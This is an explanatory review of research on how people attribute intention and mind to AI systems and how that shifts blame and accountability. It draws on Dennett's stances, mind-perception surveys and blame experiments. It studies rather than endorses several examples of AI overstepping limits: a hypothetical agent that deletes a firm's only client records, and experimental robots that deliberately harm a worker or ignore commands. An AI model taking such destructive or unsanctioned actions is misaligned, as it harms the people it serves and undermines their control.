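# Attributing intentional action to AI systems, and what it does to accountability and human control

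## What does it mean to treat an AI system as acting intentionally?

To treat an AI system as acting intentionally is to explain what it does by what it wants, believes and plans, as one would explain a person's conduct. People often do this in everyday talk, as when they say that a chatbot "refused" or a coding assistant "went rogue". The habit matters most with AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over several steps with limited human direction, because they can do damage before anyone checks what they are doing. Psychologists study the habit as a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to nonhuman things. Philosophers ask when such descriptions are correct, and courts and companies have to settle who is accountable for the damage. A common worry in these discussions is that people who attribute a mind to an AI system will stop looking for the people responsible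 for it.

In a hypothetical case, a small accounting firm's server is nearly full. An engineer at the firm tells an AI agent, rented from a software vendor, to free some disk space. The agent lists the largest folders, prints "I will delete the archive folder, since it is large and unused", and deletes it. The folder held the firm's only copy of its client records.

### Three ways to describe the deletion

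In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a complicated thing will do. His example was a chess-playing computer, but the strategies apply equally to the deleted records.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a system will do from the actual state of its hardware and the laws of nature. In principle, somebody could trace the deletion through every transistor in the server, though Dennett thought doing this for the chess computer would be pointless. In practice, people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns. A technician who asks whether the deleted data are still on the disk is taking this stance, because the question is about the disk and not about anyone's conduct.

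Taking the design stance means predicting what a system will do from what its makers built it to do, assuming that every part works. The vendor gave the agent a delete command but no step that checks for a backup. Anyone who knows this can predict that the agent will eventually delete something irreplaceable. They can also ask who left out the check and who at the firm gave the agent permission to delete.

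People can switch from describing an AI system as a mind to describing it as a machine without considering who designed it. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two versions of the design stance that Dennett's writing mixes together. In the "teleological" version, the observer assumes only that the parts have functions. In the "intentional designer" version, the observer also assumes that a designer with goals and beliefs gave the parts those functions. An employee who says "the clean-up tool has no backup check" can be taking the teleological version, without thinking of the vendor.

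An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. If the observer assumes that the agent wants space and believes the folder is unused, the observer will predict that it will delete the folder. This takes a few seconds and no knowledge of the code. The prediction goes wrong where the system's design falls short of the rational ideal. For example, an observer who assumes that the agent also wants to protect the firm's records will expect it to look for a backup first, but it doesn't. The explanation now centers on the agent, and the vendor and the engineer appear only as part of its circumstances, if at all.

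Dennett's test for an intentional system is very easy to pass. If the strategy works on a thing, the thing qualifies, whatever its materials and whether or not it is conscious. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood*, even let in a potted ivy that "wants" to get out of the shade, while insisting that it takes a good deal more to be a person who is accountable. Theriault and Young (2014) likewise observe that people can say a car has "a mind of its own" and still understand that a real mind might need something like a brain. An employee who says "it decided to wipe our archive" may therefore hold no view whatever about whether software has a mind. (Whether AI systems really have intentions is a separate question.)

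### Perceiving a mind

Mind perception is the judgment that a thing has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. This is stronger than a prediction tactic. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) examined whether people make this judgment on a single scale, from less mind to more. They collected 2,399 completed online surveys. In each survey, the respondent compared 13 characters, two at a time, on one mental capacity (such as feeling pain) or one personal judgment (such as which character they liked more). The characters included a baby, an adult woman, a frog, a dog, God and the robot Kismet.

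The ratings of 18 capacities fell into two groups. Perceived experience covers feelings such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, along with seven other capacities. Perceived agency covers planning, self-control, memory, thought, communication, morality and the recognition of emotion. The two don't always go together, since respondents credited God with a lot of agency but little experience. The more agency a character seemed to have, the more respondents thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience), whereas how painful they would find it to harm the character was more closely tied to its perceived experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency).

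The survey is good evidence that people generally connect agency with deserving punishment. But the 0.82 correlation is across 13 characters, only one of them a machine, and part of it arises because morality is one of the seven agency capacities. It does not show that staff at the accounting firm would blame the agent more if the vendor gave it a more purposeful manner. The capacity for desire was also grouped with experience rather than agency, although wanting something is part of what people mean by acting on purpose.

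### Doing something on purpose

The word "intentional" has two senses here. Dennett capitalized "Intentional" when he meant anything to do with beliefs and desires, to distinguish it from intentional action, meaning action done on purpose. A person can take the intentional stance toward an AI agent and still wonder whether it destroyed records on purpose.

In a set of studies in 1997, the psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe identified five parts of the ordinary concept of intentional action: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to perform the action, awareness of performing it, and the skill to perform it. An observer can fairly easily find all five in "the agent deleted the folder". The desire was for disk space, and the agent showed belief and intention by printing that it would delete the folder to free space. Its log recorded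 the command as it ran, which may pass for awareness, and the command worked through skill rather than luck.

This scheme distinguishes wanting from intending. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, argued that people recognise an intention by three marks: it concerns the agent's own action, it results from reasoning instead of feeding into it, and it carries commitment. In one test, students chose the missing verb in a sentence about a man named Carl and a large charity donation. When the donation was the conclusion of Carl's reasoning, 97% picked an intention verb such as "decide" or "plan", compared with 43% when Carl still knew too little about charities to decide. An AI agent that prints its plans produces the kind of sentence that people read as an intention. For example, "I will delete the archive folder, since it is large and unused" has the form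 of a conclusion about the agent's own next action.

If the description is changed to "the agent destroyed the only copy of the records", the action no longer meets the conditions of belief and awareness, because nothing in the log suggests that the agent had registered the lack of a backup. Some observers may call the destruction intentional anyway. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, report that people judge what someone intended by that person's psychology, but judge whether someone acted intentionally partly by whether the behaviour was morally good or bad. Because losing everybody's records is bad, an angry client might grant that the agent never intended to destroy the only copy and still say that it did so intentionally.

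### From intention to blame

Blame is the judgment that someone or something is at fault for a harm. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) set out a "path model" of how people arrive at it. The observer first notices that an event violated a norm, such as the norm that an accounting firm should not lose its clients' records. The observer then considers what caused the event. If lightning had destroyed the firm's server, the clients might be furious, but they would have no one to blame. The norm must also apply to whoever caused the event, and they must be able to understand norms and adjust their behaviour to them, which is why people don't blame infants.

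Once the observer has found a suitable culprit, the observer asks whether it acted intentionally. If it did, the observer considers its reasons and assigns less blame the better they justify the act. If it didn't, the observer asks whether the culprit should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether it could have (capacity, which includes being able to foresee the event). The steps need not be slow or conscious, and an observer who already knows the later answers can skip ahead.

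Suppose that a client of the firm accepts the AI agent as a suitable target for blame. If the client thinks the agent destroyed the records intentionally, the client will next weigh its reason, and "the disk was full" is a poor excuse. If the client thinks the destruction was unintentional, it is easy to grant that the agent had the capacity to prevent the loss, since it could have searched for a second copy. It is harder to grant that the agent had an obligation to do so, because that means rented software can have duties to an accounting firm's clients. A client who finds that idea silly will stop considering the agent and turn to the humans.

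The engineer, the vendor and the firm's managers all fall on the unintentional branch of the model. The engineer's job carried a duty of care, and the engineer could have made a backup or restricted the agent's permissions. The vendor could have built in a check. The managers kept only one copy of essential records. According to Malle and colleagues, even a modest causal contribution should be enough to make an observer ask about intention, so an observer can consider blaming each of these people. Blame in this model is also not a fixed amount to be divided, so a client can blame the agent severely and the vendor just as severely. If blaming the agent does reduce blame for the vendor, some further psychological process has to explain it.

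The evidence is weakest on obligation. As Malle and colleagues acknowledged in 2014, most studies held it constant by using stories in which the culprit clearly had a duty, although the few that varied it found a considerable effect. This is a problem in the accounting firm's case, where the vendor and the engineer would argue mostly about who had the duty to check.

People also use "responsible" to mean several different things, and blame is only one of them. Someone is morally responsible if they meet the conditions for deserving blame, whether or not anyone thinks they do. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that a person can be blameworthy even when it is inappropriate to blame them, for instance when the critic is guilty of the same fault. A manager who never backed up anything either is badly placed to lecture the engineer. Acting on purpose doesn't by itself establish moral responsibility.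 Van der Woerdt and Haselager, in *When robots appear to have a mind*, give the example of a juvenile who is motivated and able to commit a crime, but whom many legal systems would not hold fully accountable.

Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain what happened and bear the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. *Between Hammer and Terminator* (Sileno and Zurek, 2023) defines these terms slightly differently, using "liability" for moral blame as well, but it shows how a company can divide such roles: an employee breaks the rules, accountants keep the records that an investigation will need, and the company is legally liable. At the accounting firm, the clients might blame the AI agent while the engineer is morally responsible, the vendor owes an explanation and the firm owes the clients money. A survey in which people blame an AI agent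 therefore doesn't show whether any company has escaped its duties.

### The claim in four links

With these terms in place, the worry about seeing minds in machines comes out as a chain of four links:

1. Cues in a system's behaviour, design or description lead people to perceive a mind in it.
2. People take a system with a perceived mind for a self-directed agent, whose decisions are opaque (no one can find out the reasons for them) and beyond human control.
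3. Blame and accountability then shift toward the system and away from the people and companies behind it.
4. People give the system's decisions more weight.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest that even a cue as slight as grammar might strengthen anthropomorphism, though without properly causing it. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", for example, the verb casts the program as a speaker. "The agent deleted the records" has the same structure.

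The intentional stance is a way of predicting a system, and people use it when other ways fail. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers had already become too complex for their own designers to view from the design stance. On this account, a system's opacity leads people to attribute a mind to it, so it is odd to argue that perceiving a mind leads people to see the system as opaque and uncontrollable. A study that finds the two perceptions together would not, by itself, show which produced the other.

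Explaining a system's behavior by its beliefs and intentions does not logically commit anyone to holding it responsible either. In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Dennett agreed that judgments of responsibility rest on explanations in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, but distinguished a further "personal stance", in which one treats the system as a member of the moral community. Dennett wrote that moving from the intentional stance to the personal stance might often be "psychologically irresistible", but that the personal stance is "logically distinct". A hunter can outwit a tiger by reasoning about what it believes without taking the personal stance toward it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people also separate the two stances with AI agents.

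The worry that blame would shift is older than today's AI agents. Van der Woerdt and Haselager, writing about humanoid robots, had warned that owners and developers might distance themselves, perhaps without noticing it, from harms that their robots caused. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) named this idea "accountability shift" in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a catalogue of 21 risks written mostly at DeepMind. They wrote that if a language system seems to have intent, agency and identity, people may view it as responsible for what it does, and this may obscure its developers' responsibilities. They also described users who give up effective control by trusting a chatbot blindly, which differs from losing control by believing that no one could have it. They listed the whole topic as an "anticipated" risk, meaning that its likelihood was still to be established.

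## When do people see an AI system as having a mind of its own?

When researchers ask, people on average say that AI systems have a modest ability to plan and almost no ability to feel. That is less of a mind than everyday talk about chatbots that "refuse" and agents that "go rogue" would suggest.

*People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports the newest national figures, from a survey of 1,344 US adults that the Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit, ran in November 2026. About 17% thought that some current AI systems were sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences such as pleasure and pain. The figure was 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the change is within the margin of error of about three points. Belief that AI systems have emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 and then fell back to its 2021 level, even though far more people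 now use these systems.

Many people are unsure whether sentient AI already exists. In the institute's 2024 survey, 38% said they were not sure, 17% said it does, and 45% said it doesn't (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

These percentages are about feeling, but the worry about accountability mostly concerns planning and deciding. A client of the accounting firm could be certain the AI agent feels nothing and still think it chose to delete the archive. The surveys don't measure how many people think this way.

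### Which systems seem to have more of a mind

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 US adults rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, a river, an ant, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw a random 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered eight questions about each on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions on perceived agency were about how far the thing can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can control itself. Those on perceived experience were about pain and pleasure. The rest covered "moral agency" (how far the thing can itself act well or badly) and "moral patiency" (how far others can wrong it).

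| Average rating | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | Rock, 4.0 | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Perceived experience | Plate, 3.6 | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.3 | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 54.6 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.7 | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | 95.4 |

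Cicero is a program by Meta that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Participants read that it can use "deceptive strategies", and wording like that may have raised its score. Jennie is a robotic puppy. AgentGPT was the system most like the accounting firm's agent. Participants read that it could carry out tasks autonomously, and they rated it as having about as much agency as a chicken and slightly more than ChatGPT.

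Participants rated nearly every AI system close to zero on experience. They thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, and they rated even Jennie, with its lifelike movements and sounds, far below an ant. But an average near zero can hide a minority who disagree. In an earlier national survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, 10% of people believed ChatGPT was sentient.

Ratings of AI systems' agency have not clearly risen as the technology has improved. In the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, people rated the robot Kismet's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child. Kismet placed higher than almost any AI system in the 2025 study, although the two studies used different questions and comparisons.

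The self-driving car's moral agency score is the most relevant to blame. It was statistically indistinguishable from a chimpanzee's, and Ladak and colleagues write that people rated the car to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. Participants gave the car this score even though they had just read that it drives "with human supervision".

But the score averages two answers, one about the car's responsibility and one about how morally wrong it would be for the car to harm a person. Someone who thinks it would be terrible for a car to run over a pedestrian could raise the score without holding the car responsible. Ladak and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions can't fully separate responsibility placed on an AI system from responsibility placed on its owners or developers, although an extra analysis led them to doubt that this explains the result. Participants also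 gave the corporation much more moral agency than any of the AI systems, so they still recognized that companies can do wrong.

Perceived mind also explains little of these moral ratings. Cicero had the most perceived agency of the AI systems, but it scored above only the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the chess program AlphaZero on moral agency. Across the AI systems, ten extra points of perceived agency went with about three extra points of moral agency. Agency and experience together accounted for only 11% of the variation. Ladak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may also respond to how much harm a system could do. A car can kill someone, and Wysa, a mental health chatbot rated just below the car, could badly hurt a vulnerable user.

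All 975 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and Prolific users seem to see less mind in AI than other Americans do. When Pauketat and colleagues also gave the 2024 survey to 1,510 Prolific users, 11% thought that sentient AI exists, compared with 17% of the nationally representative sample. Their average score for perceived mind was also lower (40.6 against 45.6). The Prolific users had more experience with AI, but neither this nor their age, income or politics explained the gap. The 2025 ratings may therefore be somewhat low for the country as a whole, though the ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

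### Autonomy and sentience

An AI system is autonomous to the extent that it selects its own means or goals without outside direction, and sentient if it can feel. The accounting firm's agent had some autonomy because it picked which folder to delete, and it would have had that autonomy even if it couldn't feel anything. People tend to confuse the two ideas. In a pilot study for the experiments described next, participants named free will as a mark of both autonomy and sentience.

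In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults, again from Prolific, to try to separate the ideas. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up. Each version of the text contained a list of seven facts and a short story.

In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze entered the room, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards. Other participants read matching texts in which Corion lacked the capacity in question. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime, before rating Corion's mind and answering questions about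 AI in general.

The first experiment varied only Corion's autonomy and the second only its sentience, and participants inferred the other capacity from what they read. In the first, those who read that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher, out of 100, than those who read that it wasn't. In the second, those who read that it could feel rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who read that it couldn't. In the third and fourth experiments, every participant learned about both capacities, in one of four combinations. The description of one capacity still affected ratings of the other, but much less.

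People who are told only that a machine has feelings will assume that it also sets its own goals, but they mostly give up that assumption when told that it doesn't. This is useful evidence on the second step, from perceiving a mind to seeing a self-directed agent.

The two ideas had different effects on participants' other judgments:

- **Perceived mind.** Sentience mattered far more. In the fourth and largest experiment, with 1,451 people, it accounted for 49% of the variation in perceived mind once the effect of autonomy was set aside, while the corresponding figure for autonomy was 11%. Part of this gap comes from the questionnaire, which counted "having feelings" as well as "thinking analytically" towards a mind.
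- **Moral consideration.** Both ideas made people slightly more likely to agree that AI systems deserve respect and fair treatment. Sentience had the larger effect when participants learned about both capacities.
- **Perceived threat.** Autonomy made people think AI more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where the text left Corion's autonomy open. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that participants there found a feeling machine threatening because they took it to be autonomous too.

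The effect on threat was small. In the first experiment it was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and in the fourth it accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Autonomy did not increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments. The questions about threat were also quite general, such as whether AI may harm future generations. Nobody asked participants whether Corion's boss could have switched it off, so the experiments do not show whether people see an autonomous system as beyond human control.

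Another reason to keep autonomy and sentience apart is that a person can be right about one and wrong about the other. Pauketat and colleagues write that some AI systems already have a degree of autonomy, while experts agree that sentient ones do not yet exist. On that view, an employee can reasonably think the clean-up agent picked the folder by itself, but would be mistaken to think it enjoyed the job. A survey question about sentience would detect only the second belief.

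### Why people's answers and reactions can differ

All of these figures come from asking people directly what they think, which may miss a good deal. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) reviews research in which people's behaviour towards a machine does not match what they say about it. The same person may perceive a mind in an AI system in one situation and deny it in another.

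Some of this research borrows the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists developed for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves the marble while Sally is out of the room, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to keep track of what Sally believes. Researchers can replace Sally with a robot and see whether adults predict its behaviour by attributing a false belief to it. Adults' predictions may not reliably indicate whether they will say the robot has a mind.

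One explanation is that someone talking to a chatbot needs to guess what it will do next, and attributing thoughts to it is a quick way of guessing. According to the research that Banks and Li review, people rely on this shortcut especially when they have a lot else to think about. Someone filling in a questionnaire, by contrast, can stop and remember that the chatbot is a program. Calling a chatbot "sentient" is also a strong claim, and people can easily reject it while still expecting the chatbot to "remember" what they told it yesterday. They may simply be taking Dennett's intentional stance.

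Another line of research holds that people apply social habits to machines without thinking about minds at all. A person who thanks a chatbot may just be polite by habit, so not every implicit reaction should be treated as a sign of a hidden belief.

Banks and Li also ran a small experiment. They recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and had each chat for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a companion made with the app Replika. Beforehand, half read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion" and half read that it had neither. After the chat, on a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated Jackie's capacity for experience at 2.3 on average and its agency at 3.9. Which description they had read made no reliable difference to how their ratings of mind changed.

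The descriptions of Corion had changed people's ratings far more. Perhaps 15 minutes with a real chatbot affects people's ratings more than a paragraph about it does. But with 46 participants, Banks and Li's experiment could detect only a large effect. They also measured only what participants said, so we can't tell whether participants reacted to Jackie as if it had a mind.

### People who build their own companions

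People who build their own AI companions are an interesting test because they know how the systems work. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten people who had built or modified AI agents to serve as partners or friends. The interviewees had added features to general-purpose language models, such as long-term memory, tools and timers that activate the agent when nobody has written to it.

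They understood these mechanisms and still felt that their agents made choices. One woman, P1, had set up a monitoring program that reported its observations to her companion. She said "I know AI has no consciousness now", but also said that her companion felt more like a being with a soul.

Behaviour that people can't predict may itself encourage them to see a mind. Another participant, P10, had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later, after a scheduled wake-up, her agent searched the school's website without being asked, which she found very moving. When the interviewers asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered the behaviour, she said that "waking him up was programmed" but that what he wanted to do was "something he decided at that moment".

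The other half of the study helps explain why she drew the line there. Feng, Xiao and Shen inspected twelve public code repositories: four for companions, four for assistants, one for both purposes, and three for components such as memory. In most of the systems, ordinary code determines when the system has a chance to act, and the language model's output determines what it does.

In a companion called pulse, for example, a timer regularly wakes the model and lets it choose between exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting. The program saves a short note about the choice, even if it was to rest, and includes that note in later prompts, so the companion may tell the returning user how it spent the afternoon. One of the assistants used the same sort of idle time to merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions in its memory. The two processes are technically much the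 same, but only pulse keeps a record of its activities.

The systems also differ in whether code or the model makes the final decision about sending a message, and a user can't tell which from the conversation. A companion called Miru can propose a message, but the program checks whether the user has recently been active before delivering it. Another companion, dylan-heartbeat, sends whatever the model writes directly to the user's phone unless the model explicitly selects no action. If that companion messages someone at a bad moment, the user may read it as eagerness when the cause is a default that a developer chose.

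P10 therefore described the software fairly accurately. She had programmed the waking but not the search. However, how it felt to her can't settle whether the model "decided" in the way a person does.

The interviews are weak evidence about people in general. Feng and colleagues found all ten interviewees through one social media platform. All were women aged 19 to 37, and nine described their agents as romantic partners. The researchers did not independently check how the interviewees had set up their agents, and they read the code in the repositories without running it. They also chose people who already had a lasting relationship with an agent, and had no comparison group whose agents lacked open choices. So the study can't show that open choices cause people to see an agent as autonomous. People who already love their agent may look for signs of a will and find them in whatever choices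 the software leaves open.

Some interviewees acted on their agents' supposed wishes. P9 built a file in which her agent could record desires, and P3 deleted much of her instructions to her agent after it complained that they were too controlling, though she kept the right to step in when it made errors. P6 let her agent act freely in most things but had it ask for confirmation before spending money. When P1's agent modified files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, she restricted it to reading files. These women saw their agents as having minds of their own but continued to control them, which is not what one would expect from the second link in the chain. However, they had access to the settings, which users of a company's finished product may not have.

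## Does seeing a mind in an AI system make people blame it?

In experiments, seeing a mind in an AI system usually makes people blame it more, but not by much. People who perceive more of a mind tend to assign the system more blame when something goes wrong, and researchers can raise that blame by changing how they describe the system. Even then, people blame the humans involved more than the AI.

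In *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) asked people about seven real events, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked almost only women with lighter skin. People who read about a harmful outcome rated the AI's part in it as more wrong, but they did not think worse of the organisation, the programmer or the users. Only 43.5% were sure that a moral violation had taken place.

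Participants who perceived more mind in the AI also rated its behaviour as more intentional and more wrong. The causation could run either way, because someone who is angry with a machine may then credit it with bad intentions. To test whether perceiving a mind increases blame, a researcher has to change how much mind people perceive and measure whether their blame changes.

### An AI that enjoys hiking

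Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, first tested whether people who see more of a mind in an AI also blame it more, and then whether leading people to see a mind in it increases blame. In Study 1, 180 people each read about three of five cases based on real incidents. In one, a photo service's AI labelled pictures of a man's African American friends as gorillas. In another, an AI put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants rated how much agency and experience they perceived in the AI, and then divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties.

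On average, people assigned 7.8% of the blame to the AI, 40.5% to the programmer, 34.8% to the company and 16.9% to the government. Each extra point of perceived mind, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 3.8 more percentage points for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company. The AI's share rose about equally with perceived agency (a correlation of 0.36) and perceived experience (0.39), while the company's share fell slightly with both (−0.19 and −0.23). For comparing agency and experience, these correlations are safer to use than the regression results in the article's text, which gives the same coefficient, 4.09, for the AI and the company even though their shares moved in opposite directions.

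In Study 2, Joo described the AI to some of the 163 participants as an "AI-powered program" and to others as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee, reading and hiking, has a dog and whose favourite film is *Star Wars*. The human description raised perceived mind from 2.31 to 3.03, which is still low on a seven-point scale, and blame for the AI rose from 2.36 to 3.03. Participants liked, trusted and feared the two versions about equally, so those feelings don't explain the difference.

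This time participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7, and the company's rating did not fall. It rose from 5.63 to 6.04, and the programmers' rose from 5.78 to 6.13, though both changes could be due to chance.

In Study 3, participants again divided 100% of the blame. Only the AI had clearly appeared as a character in the earlier stories, which might have drawn blame to it, so Joo gave the other parties roles too. In the new story, a programmer, Hana, had built the AI, and a company, Videy, had planned and paid for it. Videy's AI management team shared the final decision about which videos were safe for children. The AI then showed gruesome cartoons to a three-year-old.

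Some of the 101 participants read about an AI called "Tony", described as a fun-loving guitarist who could make intentional decisions, while others read about a nameless AI. Those who read about Tony gave the AI 10.2% of the responsibility and the company 23.2%, compared with 5.8% and 29.5% in the other group. The evidence for both differences is weak, because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach significance. Even then, the p-values (0.04 and 0.045) were only just below the usual limit of 0.05.

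### Why the company's blame fell only when the shares had to add up

When people divide 100% of the blame, any extra blame for the AI must come out of someone else's share. They can therefore give the company a smaller share without thinking it is less at fault. If we convert Study 2's average ratings into shares of a total, the company's share falls from 30.0% to 29.6% when the AI has hobbies. Participants rated the company as slightly more at fault in that case, but the AI's rating rose proportionally more.

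Rating each party separately removes this constraint, and the path model of Malle and colleagues doesn't impose it either. Joo suggests that separate ratings also make it harder for people to tell the parties' roles apart, so that they spread blame more broadly.

The arithmetic doesn't fully explain the results, though, because it requires someone's share of the blame to fall, but not the company's in particular. In Study 3 the company's share fell by about 6.3 percentage points, while the AI's rose by 4.4 and the programmer's by 2.8. The management team worked most closely with the AI, but its share fell by less than one point. With about 50 people in each group, this pattern may be noise. The studies also used different stories, so the question format wasn't the only difference between them.

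Still, only Study 2 could have shown people becoming more lenient towards the company in absolute terms, and it didn't. Shares are the better measure when people really have to divide a fixed sum, such as compensation.

### What the robot knew

Hobbies make an AI seem more human in a general way. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested more specifically whether people attribute mens rea to robots. Mens rea is the legal term for the states of mind that make a person guilty, such as knowing about a risk and taking it anyway.

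In their experiment, 513 people in the US read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. In some versions, Jarvis knew about the pollution. In some, a dry season left many people seriously ill, and in others, heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered.

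People judged the act about equally wrong whatever kind of agent Jarvis was. Blame depended mainly on Jarvis's knowledge. With the other factors set aside, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the kind of agent for about 4%. Among the 181 people who read about the robot, those who agreed more strongly that it "knew" blamed it more (a correlation of 0.57), as did those who agreed more strongly that it "wanted" to pollute the water (0.47). On average, however, people leaned towards denying that the robot wanted to.

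Stuart and Kneer concluded that people attribute real knowledge to robots and don't just mean "knew" loosely, as when someone says that a phone knows where it is. They asked participants how far they agreed that Jarvis knew, "knew" (in scare quotes), had information or was aware. If participants had been speaking loosely, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot, but they didn't.

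That conclusion seems too quick. Participants did not have to choose among the statements, and their ratings of the plain and scare-quoted versions for the robot were almost perfectly correlated (0.97). A person who thinks the robot knew only in a manner of speaking could agree with all four. Many participants had also just read that Jarvis knew, so their agreement may show only that they were paying attention.

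Surprisingly, people also blamed the robot less when its fertilizer made people ill than when rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people want a human to answer for the harm and so play down the robot's guilt. If so, people would be least inclined to blame AI systems when somebody gets hurt. But the effect was small, and it did not reappear when Stuart and Kneer tested a similar story.

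That second experiment, which Kneer and Stuart (2021) describe in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, was about how sophisticated a robot has to be before people blame it. Each of the 347 participants read about one of three robots:

- The simplest had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health.
- The middle one had those concepts too, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people think (an ability that psychologists call theory of mind).
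- The most advanced also had something like emotions. For example, it learned "distress" by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor.

All three were aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway.

People blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less willing to agree that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. They blamed the middle robot and the most advanced one about equally, so the emotions did not increase blame. Yet they thought using the fertilizer was equally wrong for all three. This pattern fits the order of steps in the path model.

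Kneer and Stuart place the threshold for blame at theory of mind. But the middle robot differed from the simplest one in several ways, and its concepts may matter more than its theory of mind. A robot with no concept of human health can hardly know that it is endangering anyone's health. An AI agent built on a language model can write fluently about clients, backups and irreplaceable records, so people would presumably group it with the middle robot.

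Participants also blamed the farming company slightly less when it used the more sophisticated robots. Kneer and Stuart conclude from this that blame moves from the user to the machine, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

### A robot that kills on purpose

*Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, 2022) examined what happens when people think an AI system meant to do harm, whereas the robot in the potato fields only ran a risk. In the first of three experiments, 276 people read about George, a factory robot, and Lucy, who maintained the machines. In one version, George had learned that he could work faster without Lucy, and he intentionally crushed her head. In another, he malfunctioned and killed her by accident, and in a third, his intentions were unclear.

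Participants rated George's blame at 4.35 out of 7 when he killed Lucy on purpose and 2.93 when he killed her by accident. In both cases they blamed the company and the developers more than George. They blamed the company and the developers about as much for the accident as for the deliberate killing.

In the second experiment George only cut Lucy, and in the third he ignored her commands and cost the company about a fifth of its quarterly profit. Participants again blamed George more when he acted on purpose, and this time they also blamed the company and the developers more.

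People also attributed more agency and more experience to George when he hurt Lucy on purpose than when he malfunctioned. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba tested which of the two linked his intention to the blame he received. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. In both experiments with a human victim, experience provided the link and agency played no detectable part. This is surprising because agency was associated with deserving punishment in the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues.

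In the lost-profit experiment, people blamed George more for acting on purpose, but they did not perceive reliably more mind in him. So believing that a machine acted intentionally can lead people to blame it more without seeing more mind in it, at least as the questionnaire measured mind.

### Calling a machine an autonomous robot

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) described ordinary accidents and varied only what the machine was called. In their first study, 145 people each read eight short stories. In one, a car worker was repairing a conveyor belt when a sharp metal rod went through their shoulder. The machine moving the rod was called either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine".

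The robot label raised perceived agency by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale and blame by 0.29. Perceived agency accounted for about half of the increase in blame. The label did not change how much people blamed the manager responsible for safety.

A second study, with 143 people, produced similar results and added questions about the capacity to feel. Participants thought both robots and machines felt almost nothing, so a difference in perceived feeling can't explain why they blamed the robots more.

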